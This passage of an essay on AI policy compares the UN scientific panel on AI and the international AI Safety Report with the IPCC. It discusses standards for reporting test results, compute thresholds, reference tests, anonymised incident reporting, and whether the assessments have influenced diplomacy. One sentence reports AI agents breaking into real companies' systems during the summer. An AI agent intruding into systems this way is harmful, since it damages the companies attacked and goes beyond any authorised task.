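The Safety Report's team left subjects such as bias and privacy partly to the UN Panel. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel covered the harms of existing AI systems in much less depth than catastrophic risks, though it does have sections on human rights and child safety. If they are right, some subjects have lost space in the Safety Report without gaining much in the Panel's report. The two teams could prevent this by agreeing in writing on who covers what, which is one of the links Pouget and colleagues suggested for their own pair of reports.

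### Agreeing on what to measure

Even an AI assessment that copied the IPCC perfectly would not produce measurements. When the Panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described its findings on AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified", according to the United Nations. But the Panel assesses existing research, so it can only be as sure of a figure as the people who produced it.

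Bommasani thinks measurement is a promising place to start, because researchers who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that they need better data. One modest step would be a standard for reporting test results, which is among the research priorities in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A useful standard would require a company to state which version of the model it tested, how many attempts and which tools the model was given, and how much computing power the model used. With such a standard, readers would have known in December 2024 whether the o3 model that scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath was the one OpenAI planned to sell.

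Training compute needs a common counting rule too. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Researchers also disagree about whether to count all stages of training or only the first and largest. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first stage and 4 × 10²⁴ afterwards, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over a 10²⁵ threshold, but the first stage alone is under it.

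Standards like these would cost companies very little money. Developers that sell large models in Europe already have to document their training compute. Companies would mainly lose the freedom to present results in the most flattering way, and they would reveal something about their budgets to rivals.

Reference tests would cost more. A public body could keep a set of tasks private and run every leading model on them under the same conditions, much as NOAA keeps the gas cylinders that other laboratories use to calibrate theirs. Researchers would first have to agree on which tests are valid and what each costs to run, as Bommasani wants them to. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) calls for public computing power, public data and independent assessment, so that countries without AI companies can take part.

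Running the models would cost little. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, so six attempts at each would take 1,368 runs. If an average run cost $50, testing one model would cost about $68,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Timing people on long tasks would cost more. If 50 tasks each took 40 hours, four attempts at each would cost $800,000 at $100 an hour, and the body would have to pay again whenever it replaced the tasks. Companies would probably worry less about these costs than about giving an outside body access to unreleased models and being unable to withhold bad scores.

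Reference tests also can't do everything a gas cylinder can. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI testing as an immature science in which changing the prompt can significantly alter a score. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A shared test would make results comparable, but regulators would still have to decide what a high score meant.

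Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries collect data that companies won't publish, and remove or combine the sensitive parts before sharing it. The risk-modelling workshop cited a working example from aviation. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The workshop also suggested legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith, since fear of a lawsuit gives companies a reason not to report it.

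Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If an intermediary published the combined training compute of three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other two. With two companies, each would learn the other's figure. An intermediary would therefore need to include many companies or publish only rough ranges.

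Climate science also has an agreed list of what to measure. The Global Climate Observing System, which the WMO and three other international bodies sponsor, lists 55 "essential climate variables", such as sea level, soil moisture and carbon dioxide. Each must be important to understanding the climate and practical to measure at a reasonable cost. The list comes with requirements for how accurate and frequent the measurements must be and how far a series may drift.

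A list for AI would go further than Bommasani's general call for better measurement, but it could be short. It might start with the training compute of the largest models, total computing power, weekly users, scores on the reference tests and the number of serious incidents. A fixed definition of a weekly user would have been useful in 2026, when the two assessments gave user figures that nobody could compare. Companies already hold most of these numbers, so the main thing they would lose by sharing them is secrecy. The hard part for everyone else would be keeping the definitions the same long enough to see a trend.

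### Have the assessments shaped a negotiation?

Governments in Glasgow copied the IPCC's 45 per cent target into their decision, which is the best evidence that the IPCC influences negotiators. There is little sign so far that either AI assessment has had a similar effect.

The Geneva dialogue of July 2026 gave the UN Panel an audience, but its findings had few opportunities to affect decisions. Governments received the report on 1 July, five days before they met. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, each dialogue lasts at most two days and is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. The two co-chairs then write a summary. Delegates were therefore not negotiating a treaty or joint decision that the report could have influenced.

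Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

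Outside testing and incident reporting both fit the assessments' findings about the lack of independent evidence. But the signatories had also just seen AI agents break into real companies' systems over the summer, which was reason enough to want shared alerts. If the text used an assessment's definitions or figures, that would help show that the assessment made the difference, but the promises reported by The Next Web are too general for that.

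António Guterres's call of 23 November has the clearest connection to the UN Panel. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Guterres had recommended the Panel's members and presented its first report, so its work very probably informed his call. But a Secretary-General can't commit any government to a framework, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves the deadline to his successor.

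The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. Those will feed into a General Assembly review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first promised the Panel. If governments borrow a definition or a figure from the Panel, anyone will be able to find it in the text. The Panel's members control every word of their reports, but the governments they write for may also decide at that review whether the Panel continues.
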